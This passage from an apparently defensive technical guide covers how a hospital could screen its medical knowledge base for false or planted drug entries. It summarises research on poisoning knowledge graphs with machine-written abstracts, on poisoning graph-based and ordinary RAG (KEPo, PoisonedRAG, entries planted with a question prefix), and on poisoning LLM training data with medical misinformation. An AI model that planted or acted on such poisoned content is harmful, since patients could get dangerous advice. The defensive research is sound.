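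The real conflicts between the databases are over severity. Shareef and colleagues found 107 drug pairs in all three of their databases, but only 39 had the same severity rating in each. Micromedex rated the interaction between the anticoagulant apixaban and the painkiller diclofenac as major, Drugs.com as moderate and Lexicomp as minor. The databases also use different scales. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, a Swiss comparison, needed a conversion table because its three databases had four, five and six levels of risk.

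An entry that rates the interaction between apixaban and diclofenac as minor is weak evidence of poisoning, because a respected database gives the same rating. The screener should record the source of each rating and avoid averaging the ratings.

Because the databases disagree so much, the hospital would do better to combine their lists than to trust only the pairs that every database includes. It could then use the number of sources behind each pair to decide how urgently to review a conflict. *A reference set of clinically relevant adverse drug-drug interactions* started from the pairs common to the BNF, the French Thesaurus and Micromedex, which is a sensible way to choose well-established interactions for research. For screening, though, that approach would leave out about 94% of the pairs in the three databases, and the hospital would miss any entry that falsely described one of those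 pairs as safe.

### What merging adds and what it still misses

*OpenDDI* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much combining sources can add. It drew on 12 databases to build a collection for training and testing programs that predict drug interactions. In its simplest dataset, which records only whether two drugs interact, the number of drugs rose from 4,467 to 14,090 and the number of interactions from 1.4 million to 2.55 million.

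A screener would gain less than these numbers suggest. Part of the increase comes from language models, which the team used to fill in uncertain labels. Liang and colleagues call the scale inflated for this reason and because of duplicates. Labels filled in by a language model don't belong in a reference, because a model that learned a false claim in training could write that claim into the collection meant to expose it.

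Interaction counts can also measure different things. *Comprehensive evaluation of deep and graph learning* lists 4,649,441 interactions but only 645 drugs for TWOSIDES, a collection of side effects linked to drug combinations. Those drugs can form only 207,690 pairs, so the interaction count probably includes each pair once for every side effect linked to it.

Filtering can remove drugs that a hospital needs. Liang and colleagues reduced DrugBank's 1.43 million interactions to 565,731 by dropping, among others, biologics (such as antibody drugs) and compounds that contain common metals. These choices suit a benchmark based on molecular structure, but the rule on metals would exclude lithium, a psychiatric drug whose toxic dose is close to its effective dose.

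Even a well-known database can lack important interactions. Peters and colleagues searched 2014 data for 360 interactions that an expert panel had judged critical. DrugBank contained 211 and NDF-RT 207, while 88 were in neither. DrugBank lacked, for example, the interaction between simvastatin and saquinavir, an HIV drug. Multum, a commercial database, covered 91% of the list. DrugBank held 12,128 interactions at the time, less than a hundredth of its 2025 total, so it has probably filled many of these gaps.

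A more recent paper, *Dual-Pathway Fusion of EHRs and Knowledge Graphs for Predicting Unseen Drug-Drug Interactions* (Lee and Ma, 2025), identifies four documented interactions that were missing from its training graph, taken from DrugBank. One was between the breast cancer drug tamoxifen and terbinafine, an antifungal that blocks an enzyme the body uses to activate tamoxifen. The graph covered only 1,710 drugs, so these interactions may well be in the full database. But a hospital that downloaded a ready-made research graph would still lack them.

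### Why a missing triple does not refute a claim

A triple may be missing from the reference because the fact is false, new, outside the database's scope, or missed by name matching. This kind of reference is "open-world", meaning that a missing triple could be true or false. A train timetable, by contrast, is closed-world, so if it lists no train at 3 a.m., there isn't one.

Treating a triple as false because the reference lacks it would produce many false alarms. Among drugs that all three references cover, Kontsioti and colleagues found only 42.8% of the BNF's interactions in the French Thesaurus. A screener who made this mistake with the Thesaurus would reject the other 57%.

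Programs that predict drug interactions often learn from data that treats unlisted drug pairs as non-interacting. Liang and colleagues, for example, sampled pairs that DrugBank does not list and labelled them as negative examples. They acknowledge that these pairs are "unlabeled rather than verified non-interactions". A program's prediction that two drugs don't interact should therefore never count as contradicting an entry that says they do.

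A structured check needs three possible verdicts for each claim.

| Verdict | When it applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | The reference contains a fact that cannot be true together with the claim | Hold the entry and have someone examine both the entry and the reference |
| Supported | The reference contains the claim, or facts that imply it, under the same conditions | Pass the claim, but keep checking the rest of the entry |
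| Not covered | Neither of the above | Look for an independent source, starting with the claims that could do most harm |

If two references disagree, one may support a claim that the other contradicts. The reviewer should see both results, because either reference could be out of date.

Even an up-to-date graph does not cover entry 3, "Pritelivir prevents shingles". Such a graph might contain "pritelivir, treats, herpes simplex lesions", but that is compatible with the claim, since one drug can work against two diseases. To contradict entry 3, the reference would need evidence that pritelivir does not prevent shingles, such as a failed trial.

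If the entry instead read "The FDA has approved pritelivir to prevent shingles," the verdict would be "contradicted", because the FDA's record of its own approvals is complete and doesn't include this one. The hospital can treat a few relations as closed in this way, including approved uses and the contraindications on a current label. The complete list of contraindications also lets the screener notice the ones missing from entry 4. Closing a relation is safe only while its list is current, so each closed list needs an expiry date.

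The words "under the same conditions" in the table matter for entry 2 because a reference can support the entry's claim about the disease without covering the daily dose. A program that checks the whole sentence as a single claim could then mark a potentially fatal instruction as supported.

Import scripts can also record missing information as "no interaction". According to *Retrospective cohort observation on psychotropic drug-drug interaction and identification utility*, Lexicomp's category A means "no known interaction", while "unknown" on Drugs.com means that no information is available. The BNF also has an "unknown" severity level, but uses it for interactions that experts predict without knowing how serious they would be. A script that converted all three to "no interaction" would be wrong about the BNF's pairs and would label the Drugs.com pairs without evidence.

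Sometimes the drug itself is missing from the reference. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* found 43 psychotropic drugs that Drugs.com did not index, including tiapride, which doctors use in treating alcohol withdrawal. The screener should report claims about missing drugs separately, since adding one drug to the reference could settle many of them.

### When the reference is poisoned

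Graphs extracted from papers would be the quickest to cover pritelivir, but they are also the easiest for an outsider to influence. Researchers use these graphs to rank drugs by their apparent relevance to a disease. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether one false abstract could raise a drug's rank. Their graph, built from 3,818,528 paper abstracts, linked 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes.

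The team first added one false link directly to the graph. The share of promoted drugs among the ten most relevant for the target disease rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. Next, the team tested whether the software that builds graphs would extract links from false text. They took real abstracts, swapped in the names of an unconnected drug and disease, and ran four extraction programs on the altered abstracts. Each program extracted a link for at least 30% of the 2,000 pairs.

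Finally, the team used language models to write a complete false abstract for each promoted drug and mixed it with the millions of real ones. A single abstract was enough to move 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. Because this was a simulation, the team did not have to get a false paper past a journal or preprint server.

For a structured check, the extraction result matters more than the rankings. The check only tests whether a triple is present, so one extracted triple can change a false claim from "not covered" to "supported", whatever its rank.

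Yang, Xu and colleagues found that rare and new drugs were easier to promote with false abstracts. One possible reason is that their software settled disagreements between papers about a relationship by majority vote. A false abstract about simvastatin may have to compete with hundreds of real papers, while one about a drug approved last week may have no competition. Larger and more varied knowledge graphs resisted poisoning better, and a graph built from peer-reviewed articles resisted it better than one of the same size built from preprints.

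Filtering the graph afterwards was less successful, because a filter strict enough to limit the attack also removed many real links. A detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4 missed 78.2% of the false papers even at its strict setting.

Later work has attacked graph-based RAG, in which the system converts its knowledge base into a graph and retrieves from that. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, measured how often the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to medical questions. When GraphRAG, a widely used graph-based design, searched across the whole graph, an older attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 72.2% against ordinary RAG. GRAG-Poison, an existing attack designed for graphs, reached 12.6%, and KEPo, the team's new attack, reached 43.3%. KEPo's success rate rose to 63.2% when the system searched near the terms in the question. Converting text to a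 graph therefore stopped many PoisonedRAG attacks but gave much less protection against KEPo, which was designed for graphs.

Chen and colleagues also tried three standard defences: rewording the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out suspicious commands. The best lowered KEPo's success rate only from 43.3% to 42.9%. This is unsurprising, because the defences target manipulated questions and hidden commands, while KEPo plants false facts. The team did not test a check against a separate reference.

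### Protecting the reference

The first protection is to use sources that are independent of each other. Sources with different names may still share data. PharmKG includes data from DrugBank, so an error in DrugBank could appear in both and look like agreement. BIOSNAP and ChCh-Miner, two collections described by Jin and colleagues, are almost certainly the same data, because both contain 1,514 drugs and 48,514 interactions. For each of its 50 drugs, the hospital should trace at least two sources back to where their facts came from. An official label and a commercial database are a reasonable pair, although they aren't fully independent because the database's editors will have read the label too.

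A hospital also needs to know that its copy is the one the publisher released. The publisher can compute a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and sign it with a secret key. The hospital then recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if even one character has changed. If the publisher doesn't sign its releases, the hospital can download the file from the official site and store its own hash where people who can edit the reference cannot access it. After converting the file into triples, it should store a hash of those too, because someone could alter the converted copy and leave the original intact. Neither method shows that the contents are true, because a file containing a false entry that the publisher's editors missed would still pass.

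Comparing versions can catch some of those cases. If *G* is the set of triples in a release, a program can list every difference between the old and new releases:

$$\text{added} = G_{\text{new}} \setminus G_{\text{old}} \qquad \text{removed} = G_{\text{old}} \setminus G_{\text{new}}$$

The first list contains the triples found only in the new release, and the second contains those found only in the old one. A changed severity or dose appears in both lists if the triples include those details. A pharmacist should review every removal and every lowered severity for the 50 drugs, and can sample the rest. Some removals will be legitimate, such as the removal of pregnancy from simvastatin's contraindications. The hospital should also keep the old release so that it can recheck any entries it approved under a bad release.

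This comparison also guards against a source that stops providing data. Peters and colleagues report that NDF-RT's interaction data ended in November 2014. A hospital that installed updates automatically could have lost all the interactions in its reference, and every claim about an interaction would have become "not covered" without an error message. A limit on how many triples an update may remove would have blocked that update.

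The last protection is to keep unconfirmed claims from the knowledge base out of the reference. Suppose a false abstract about pritelivir and shingles arrives in the hospital's nightly import, and a program extracts its claims and adds them to the reference graph. When the screener checks the abstract, it finds a matching triple and marks the claim as supported, but the only support is the abstract itself. New triples from papers should stay in a separate list until a person has confirmed them from a source outside the knowledge base. Each triple should also record its source document, so that the screener can exclude an entry as evidence for its own claims.

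## Extracting the claims in an entry and checking them

The invented hospital now has a protected reference for its 50 drugs, stored as a list of triples. The hospital's entries are mostly prose, and a program can't look up a sentence in that list. A structured check has to turn each sentence into claims, match their wording to the reference, and return one of the three verdicts (contradicted, supported or not covered). Every step can lose a detail, and a careless check will approve an entry that recommends daily methotrexate.

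### From a sentence to a verdict

The table follows entries 1 and 2 through a check whose reference graph holds interactions, contraindications and uses, but no doses.

| Step | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the text | "Patients taking simvastatin can safely take clarithromycin." | "For rheumatoid arthritis, start methotrexate at 7.5 mg once daily." |
| Extract a triple | simvastatin, can be safely taken with, clarithromycin | methotrexate, treats, rheumatoid arthritis |
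| Match the names | Both drugs found | Drug and disease found |
| Match the relation | "Contraindicated with" | "Treats" |
| Handle negation | The entry denies the relation | No denial |
| Look up the triple | The reference contains the contraindication | The reference contains the use |
| Verdict | Contradicted | Supported |

Recent systems mostly use a language model to extract claims. The model receives the text and instructions, and returns a list of triples, each of which should state a single claim. "Simvastatin lowers cholesterol and is safe with clarithromycin" needs two triples because the first claim is true and the second is false.

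The program then uses a terminology to replace each name with a standard concept. If the terminology lacks a name, many systems choose the concept with the closest embedding. The quality of the match depends heavily on the embedding model. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), the similarity between "renal cell carcinoma" and its abbreviation "RCC" ranged from 0.06 to 0.74 across three models.

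Relations are harder to match than names. A reference graph may have only a dozen relations, but people can write "avoid with", "do not combine with" or "stop before starting", and all of these have to be mapped to "contraindicated with". For 50 drugs and a few relations, the hospital could list these phrases by hand and have a pharmacist read and correct the list.

Embeddings are especially poor at negation. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" can score as highly similar, and recommends handling negation, uncertainty and conditions with rules. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and Gagan N. (2026) tried to retrieve biomedical papers that contradict a given statement. Their most elaborate embedding-based method had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023, about the score a system would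 get if the first correct paper always came 43rd.

A safer design uses embeddings only to find the relevant fact and then tests for negation separately. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a checker for summaries of patient records that works this way. It finds the statement in the record most similar to the one in the summary, then checks separately whether the two directly contradict each other.

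The list of phrases also has to record whether each one asserts or denies a relation, because an entry can deny a relation without using a negative word. Entry 1 denies a contraindication with the phrase "can be safely taken with". A program that looks only for negative words could match that phrase to "contraindicated with", find the resulting triple in the reference, and mark the false claim as supported.

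The lookup is simple, but the program should try both orders for relations that work both ways, such as "interacts with", though not for "treats", where the order matters. The reference may list the interaction between simvastatin and clarithromycin under only one of the two drugs.

A reference can contradict a claim without containing its exact opposite. Suppose an entry recommends simvastatin as a treatment for acute liver failure. The reference has no triple that directly negates this claim, but it lists acute liver failure as a contraindication for simvastatin. The two statements conflict under a rule that a drug should not both treat a condition and be contraindicated in it. Such rules have exceptions. For example, painkillers treat headaches, but overusing them can also cause headaches. A rule should therefore apply only when both statements concern the same patients and circumstances,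 and a conflict is a reason to have someone read the entry.

Finally, the program combines the verdicts. The hospital could hold an entry if any claim is contradicted, pass it if every claim is supported, and send the rest for a source check. This is the right rule for safety, because one wrong sentence can hurt a patient however many correct ones surround it. But it penalises long entries. If the check wrongly flags a sound claim with probability *f*, and errors on different claims are independent, an entry with *n* sound claims gets at least one false flag with probability

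$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With *f* at 5%, an entry with ten claims has a 40% chance of a false flag. An operator screening whole guidelines should either split them into short entries first or show the reviewer only the claim that failed.

### Why daily methotrexate passes

In the table above, the program dropped "7.5 mg once daily" from entry 2 during extraction, and the triple that remained was true.

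Better extraction alone doesn't solve this. Even if the program also extracted the triple "methotrexate, has starting dose, 7.5 mg once daily", a reference without doses could neither support nor contradict it, so the dose would be marked "not covered". That is an improvement only if the hospital sends uncovered doses to a pharmacist. A system that blocks only contradicted entries would still accept this entry.

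The hospital needs a table with a row for each combination of drug, disease and schedule. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores dose limits and other numerical conditions in relational tables, which a program can filter by ranges such as age or kidney function. It stores interactions and drug families in a graph. For entry 2, a query for methotrexate and rheumatoid arthritis would return 7.5 mg once weekly. Converted to weekly totals, the dose is 52.5 mg in the entry and 7.5 mg in the reference.

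The tables take more work to fill than the graph. Zhu and colleagues had language models extract facts from 100 drug documents and compared the results with a senior pharmacist's. With GPT-4o, the F1 score was 0.96 for links in the graph but 0.81 for rows in the tables, so a pharmacist should check every table row before it enters the reference.

The complete system then audited 500 points in 100 sets of inpatient records and prescriptions. It found 26 of the 37 points that had a real problem and raised nine false alarms. A pharmacist with over ten years' experience, working from memory, found 17 and raised no false alarms. The result is encouraging, but the same pharmacist identified the 37 problems in a second review, using the system's own knowledge base. The count would therefore omit any problem that the pharmacist overlooked and the knowledge base could not reveal.

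When Zhu and colleagues' system finds no dosing rule for a patient's exact circumstances, it uses a broader rule and eventually the standard adult dose. That may be reasonable for a prescription, but a screener should not do the same. If an entry is about a lymphoma whose schedule is missing from the table, the screener should return "not covered", because checking the entry against the arthritis dose would flag correct advice.

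### A graph check on poisoned models

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) brought graph-based checking into the discussion of medical data poisoning with a study of poisoned models, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models, by replacing a small share of the training tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) with medical misinformation. Replacing just 0.001% of the tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have exposed them.

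The team tried three common remedies before turning to the graph. They asked a poisoned model to keep to evidence-based medicine, gave it relevant abstracts from PubMed (a database of biomedical papers), and trained a poisoned model further on medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful text. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the instruction and the abstracts might help a commercial assistant more.

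Alber and colleagues ran the graph check on text that models wrote, and did not run it on a stored knowledge base. The steps for checking stored entries would be the same, but entries may be longer than a model's short answers and contain tables, doses and citations, so the error rates could be quite different.

According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, GPT-4 extracted triples from each passage, and the team checked them against a cut-down version of the BIOS graph with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. The team had removed synonyms from the graph, so they used embeddings from MedCPT, a model trained on PubMed searches and the articles people clicked on, to connect terms such as "lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma". Software compiled BIOS from PubMed papers, so false abstracts could enter this reference too.

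The method treats a triple as false if the graph lacks it. The team noticed that the embeddings tended to match negative relations to their positive counterparts, so they added spaCy, a language-processing tool, to detect negation and reverse the result. Their example is "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" (a stroke caused by bleeding). The program doesn't find "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke" in the graph, so it returns "false", then reverses this to "true", which is correct.

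The same logic could approve false reassurance. Suppose an entry wrongly says that two drugs do not interact, and the graph lacks the interaction. The program finds no interaction, returns "false", and reverses it to "true". Any gap in the graph would then support a claim that something is safe. A screener should reverse a result only when the graph contains the positive triple or lists every instance of the relation.

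### What the figures mean

Alber and colleagues report that their method caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Catching 91.9% (the recall) is the same as a miss rate of 8.1%. The formula for F1 also gives the precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The reported recall and F1 imply a precision of 80.3%, which matches the 0.803 in the supplement, so about one flag in five was wrong. The supplement's accuracy figures imply that the method flagged more than half of the sound passages. The share of wrong flags was still this low because most of the test passages were harmful.

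The supplement shows how the score for individual triples changed as the team added each part of the method.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.771 |
| With negation detection | 0.824 | 0.740 | 0.779 |
| With a preference for exact matches (final system) | 0.796 | 0.812 | 0.804 |
| With rules for incompatible relations | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.805 |

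Exact matching helped most. Ignoring near matches when the graph contained the exact name or relation let the program catch more false triples. This result supports using fixed name lists for the hospital's 50 drugs, with embeddings as a fallback.

The incompatibility rules added almost nothing, and the team left them out of the final system because writing such rules by hand would be impractical for a graph with many relations. (Some other tables in the supplement give 0.805 for the final system where they should give 0.804.) These rules had a narrower use than the liver-failure rule above. They helped the program choose between possible matches for a relation by discarding matches that conflicted with a better one. The result is therefore only weak evidence about rules that compare an entry's claim with a contraindication in the reference.

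Replacing BIOS with UMLS lowered F1 for passages from 0.857 to 0.818. Recall rose from 0.919 to 0.945 because the program rejected most true claims along with the false ones. UMLS contained only about 11% of the true relationships in the test. The team gives the example that UMLS has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation for it.

The supplement reports an F1 of 0.993 for triples with "idealised" extraction, far higher than its other figures. The team took true triples directly from the graph and created false ones by randomly permuting them. The graph therefore contained every true triple in the test, and the software did not have to extract any claims from text. Random permutation also tends to produce absurd claims, such as that a cholesterol drug treats a broken arm, whereas the error in entry 1 looks plausible. The score shows that the lookup software works, but it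 should not be quoted as a detection rate.

A more useful comparison is with the row marked "Manual", apparently for triples that people extracted. Its F1 for passages was 0.865, barely above the 0.857 with GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures suggest that the two tests had different proportions of harmful passages. Still, it suggests that better extraction alone would not have removed most of the errors.

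The team also set up a comparison in which GPT-4 judged each triple using only its training, without a graph. They instructed it to answer "false" whenever a claim was uncertain or outside its knowledge. The supplement includes the prompt but no scores. Like the graph check, this design would reject true news about pritelivir, because a drug approved after the model's training counts as unknown.

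### Following paths through the graph

A direct lookup fails when the reference supports a claim only indirectly, as when clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 and CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, tested a method named FAITH that follows such paths. It too checks answers from language models. GPT-4o extracts the claims, and the program matches their names to UMLS and finds the shortest path between them. It then compares each relation on the path with the relation in the claim:

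$$S(p,t) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\cos(r_i, \hat{r})$$

Here *p* is the path, *t* is the claim, and *k* is the number of concepts on the path, so the path has *k* − 1 relations. Each *r* with a subscript is the embedding of a relation on the path, and *r̂* is the embedding of the relation in the claim. *S* is the average similarity between the path's relations and the claim's relation. The program gives less weight to a path that runs through a very general concept such as "disease", because nearly everything connects to it. It gives more weight to a path whose relations often occur in the graph alongside the one in the claim. Scores run from −1 to 1, and negative scores are meant to indicate a contradiction.

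Zhou and colleagues had 20 UK clinicians rate answers to 16 medical questions, with at least two clinicians rating each answer. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings (1 would be a perfect linear match), compared with 0.081 for BLEU-4, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference answer. In a separate test on 345 summaries of clinical trials, FAITH's correlation with expert ratings was 0.61. FAITH also gave nearly the same score when GPT-4o reworded an answer, which is useful for screening because rewording a false claim doesn't make it true.

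A knowledge-base screener needs to find which claim is wrong, and FAITH did this less well. For each answer they had rated below full marks for factual accuracy, the clinicians marked the worst claim. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65, a recall of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.62. The clinicians' choice was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims in 83.6% of cases, but five claims may be most of a short answer.

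The average in the formula is also a weakness. Zhou and colleagues point out that "indication" and "contraindication" have completely different meanings, and they use embeddings to tell them apart. There is reason to doubt that embeddings can do this reliably, given the evidence on negation. For entry 1, the path might be the single link "contraindicated with", while the claim's relation might be "can be safely taken with". If those two phrases have similar embeddings, a direct contradiction could receive a positive score. An explicit list of opposed relations would avoid the problem.

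FAITH rates an answer by averaging its claim scores, which makes sense for comparing language models but not for screening. If nine claims score 0.8 and a lethal one scores −0.8, the average is still 0.64. A screener should use the lowest score or list every claim below a chosen limit.

Zhou and colleagues used UMLS with some success, even though Alber and colleagues had found it nearly useless. One likely reason is that FAITH can follow several links, while Alber's method needed a single one. Another is that FAITH marks a claim as "unverifiable" if it can't match the names, and leaves it out of the score. The quality of the graph still matters, since FAITH's performance fell when the team deleted 20% of the concepts or added 20% false links.

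### Comparing claims with text as well

A checker can compare a claim with ordinary text instead of searching for longer paths in a graph, since text may contain facts and conditions that the graph lacks. The standard tool is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a passage entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) combines natural language inference with a graph to check answers from medical RAG systems.

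Their example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, which is false because of Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness. The text model gives the claim a 0.93 probability of being entailed, since the retrieved passage doesn't mention the syndrome. The graph gives it a plausibility of 0.05. MedRAGChecker uses the graph only when the two disagree this strongly, with the text above 0.7 and the graph below 0.3. It then combines the scores:

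$$P^* = \sigma\big(\beta\,\text{logit}(p_{\text{text}}) + (1-\beta)\,\text{logit}(s_{\text{graph}})\big)$$

The logit of a probability *x* is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), and σ converts a logit back into a probability. In the example, 0.93 becomes 2.59 and 0.05 becomes −2.94. A text weight β of about 0.26 reproduces the paper's combined score of 0.18, which is low enough that the claim fails. In all other cases, the text score is used unchanged. The graph can therefore make a claim fail even when the text supports it, but can't make a claim pass when the text model rejects it.

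The team tested two graphs. DRKG, built for finding new uses for drugs, covered 62.7% of the pairs of concepts in the claims, while BioPortal, a collection of linked medical terminologies, covered 94.2%. In the paper's main results, the system labelled 29.2% of claims as contradicted when it used text alone. Adding DRKG raised this to 34.2%, and adding BioPortal lowered it to 25.2%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, because gaps in a graph produce false contradictions.

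The conclusion is plausible, but the figures are not very reliable. The paper's table for its three answer-writing models gives averages of about 19.9%, 21.1% and 15.0% for the same settings, and for one model DRKG cut the share from 20.7% to 10.4%. The program also matched names and scored claims differently for the two graphs, so coverage wasn't the only difference between them.

Human annotators agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. The paper reports these as results for claims on which the two verdicts differed, but the percentages then couldn't add up to more than 100, because two conflicting verdicts can't both match the same human label. They may come from a wider set of claims. The breakdown by subject is more useful to a hospital. Where the graph changed the verdict, the new verdict was right for 72% of 47 claims about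 a drug's harmful effects and 68% of 63 claims about treatments. The figure was 51% for gene–disease links, and the graph made the verdict worse for 23% of 58 lifestyle claims. These results fit the hospital's plan to check drug relationships first.

A screener needs to check the claims against text from a source other than the entry, because the entry entails its own claims. Other entries in the same store are unsuitable because an attacker may have planted several that agree. The official label is a better choice. The text models are weakest at identifying contradictions. Measured against GPT-4.1's judgments, their combined F1 was 95.0 for claims that the text neither supported nor contradicted, but only 41.3 for contradictions.

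The graph score has another problem. MedRAGChecker gives BioPortal claims a high score of 0.9 if one concept appears among the other's listed properties, such as its indications or contraindications. The paper doesn't mention checking that the property matches the claim. Without that check, clarithromycin's presence in simvastatin's contraindications could raise the score of a claim that the two are safe together. Anyone who reuses the method should test it on a reversed warning such as entry 1.

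Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Ji and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.0004 per claim and a speed of about 180 claims a minute on one high-end graphics processor. If the hospital's store held 10,000 entries with five claims each, processing them all would take under five hours and cost about $20.

### Claims that the reference does not cover

These systems handle unmatched claims differently, which determines what happens to entry 3, the invented claim that pritelivir prevents shingles. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, used in a system that checks whether a simulated patient's statements fit the medical record. The system accepts vague statements such as "I feel weird" when nothing in its index is similar enough to compare with them.

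| System | Treatment of an unmatched claim | Likely result for entry 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | False | Flagged, as true news about the drug would be |
| Zhou and colleagues | Left out of the score | Ignored |
| Ji and colleagues | Judged from text alone | Depends on the text supplied |
| Mansouri and colleagues | Passed if nothing similar exists | Could pass |

Each choice suits its original purpose. A patient simulator should let people be vague, and a tool for ranking language models can skip claims it can't judge. None of the four is a safe default for a knowledge base, so the hospital should keep its separate "not covered" verdict.

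### Errors that remain

Losing a qualifier is probably the most dangerous extraction error, because it can turn a false claim into a true one. ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug, can harm a fetus. If an entry recommends them for high blood pressure in pregnancy and the program extracts only "ACE inhibitors, treat, high blood pressure", the reference will support the claim. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) extends the triple with a list of conditions, such as "during pregnancy". MedRAGChecker's instructions put conditions into the relation instead. Both methods keep the qualifier, but to catch the error, the reference must also store conditions and the lookup must compare them.

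A simple safeguard is to check each sentence for details that extraction missed. If a sentence contains a number, a time interval or a group of patients that appears in none of its triples, the program should not return "supported". In entry 2, "7.5 mg" and "once daily" would both trigger this rule, even without a dosing table.

Matching a term to the wrong concept can make the program flag sound advice or miss bad advice. Azithromycin belongs to the same family of antibiotics as clarithromycin but has little effect on CYP3A4. If the program confuses the two, it may flag sound advice about azithromycin. MedRAGChecker accepts a BioPortal match when a weighted score reaches 0.5. The weights are 0.3 for spelling, 0.5 for embeddings and 0.2 for synonyms. A wrong drug with an embedding similarity of 0.9, a spelling similarity of 0.2 and no synonym match would score 0.51 and be accepted.

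This problem is worse for new drugs, because a search for the nearest embedding returns a match even when the reference lacks the right concept. A program might match pritelivir to aciclovir, an older antiviral that treats shingles, and so find support for entry 3. For drug names, the hospital should accept only exact matches to a name or listed synonym and report everything else as missing from the reference.

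Extraction can also miss a claim. Alber prompted GPT-4 to leave out vague relationships and to prioritize quality over quantity, which reduces false alarms but leaves some sentences unchecked. Ji and colleagues inspected 50 sets of extracted claims and found 12 with a fact split into redundant claims, 8 with several facts merged into one, and 3 with a claim that the original answer did not contain. An entry that yields no claims, such as the advertisement in entry 5, should receive the verdict "not covered" rather than pass by default.

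Checking an entry's claims can't expose an omission such as the one in entry 4. The program also needs to search the simvastatin record for each contraindication on the current label.

This reverse check needs accurate extraction too. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o found about 82% of the facts that belonged in the tables. At that rate, nearly one in five facts would seem to be missing from a complete record. If the store holds drug records as separate fields, the program should read those fields directly. For prose, it should search the original text for the condition and its synonyms before reporting that someone has removed it.

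## Screening entries by their position among trusted embeddings

A structured check may find no drug relationship to look up in entry 5, the planted question followed by an advertisement, but an embedding screen doesn't need one. Before the hospital admits a new entry, a program computes the entry's embedding and compares it with those of an anchor set, a collection of trusted entries from which the program learns what is normal. If the new embedding's position relative to the trusted ones is unusual, a person reviews the entry.

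### Why planted text ranks so highly

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, tested both an attack on medical text stores and a screen against it. They tried 225 combinations of three stores, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted text. The stores held textbook passages, articles from the clinical reference StatPearls, and about two million PubMed abstracts. The questions came from medical exams and biomedical research. Each planted entry, like entry 5, was a question followed by the attacker's text.

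The team counted an attack as successful if the planted entry was among the top two results for its question. This happened for 58% to 100% of questions, depending on the combination. The team then had GPT-4 reword the questions so that they no longer matched the planted copies. The success rate stayed at 80% or higher in 32 of the 45 combinations they retested, and all the lower rates came from one set of exam questions. An attacker therefore needs only a rough idea of what people ask.

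Xian and colleagues explain these results with a regularity in how embeddings combine. When someone adds text *p* after a question *q*, the embedding moves roughly at right angles to the embedding of the question:

$$f(q \oplus p) \approx f(q) + v, \qquad f(q) \cdot v \approx 0$$

Here *f* gives the embedding of a text, ⊕ joins two texts, and *v* is the movement. The team ranked entries by inner product, the numerator of the cosine formula. A movement at right angles to the question's embedding leaves the inner product unchanged, so the planted entry scores about as high against the question as the question does against itself.

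Suppose the question is at (3, 4), as in the earlier example, so its inner product with itself is 25. The advertisement moves the planted entry's embedding from that point by (−4, 3), which is at right angles to the question because −12 + 12 = 0. The entry ends up at (−1, 7), and its inner product with the question is −3 + 28, which is still 25. A system that ranks by cosine similarity would score the entry lower after the move, but the similarity would still be 0.71, an angle of 45°.

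In the team's measurements on exam questions, the angle between the movement and the question averaged between 92° and 100°, even when the added text had almost as high an inner product with the question as the question had with itself. The attack can therefore work with text on the same subject as well as with irrelevant text.

The sound passages that compete with a planted entry are also often far from the question. With Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, the five best sound textbook passages lay about 70° from their question on average, a cosine similarity of only 0.34. With MedCPT, the model trained on PubMed searches, the averages were between 41° and 53°. The planted entry has an advantage because it contains the question itself, which a sound passage usually answers without repeating. In the example above, the advertisement would have to move the entry's embedding by about 2.7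 times the length of the question's embedding to bring the angle to 70°.

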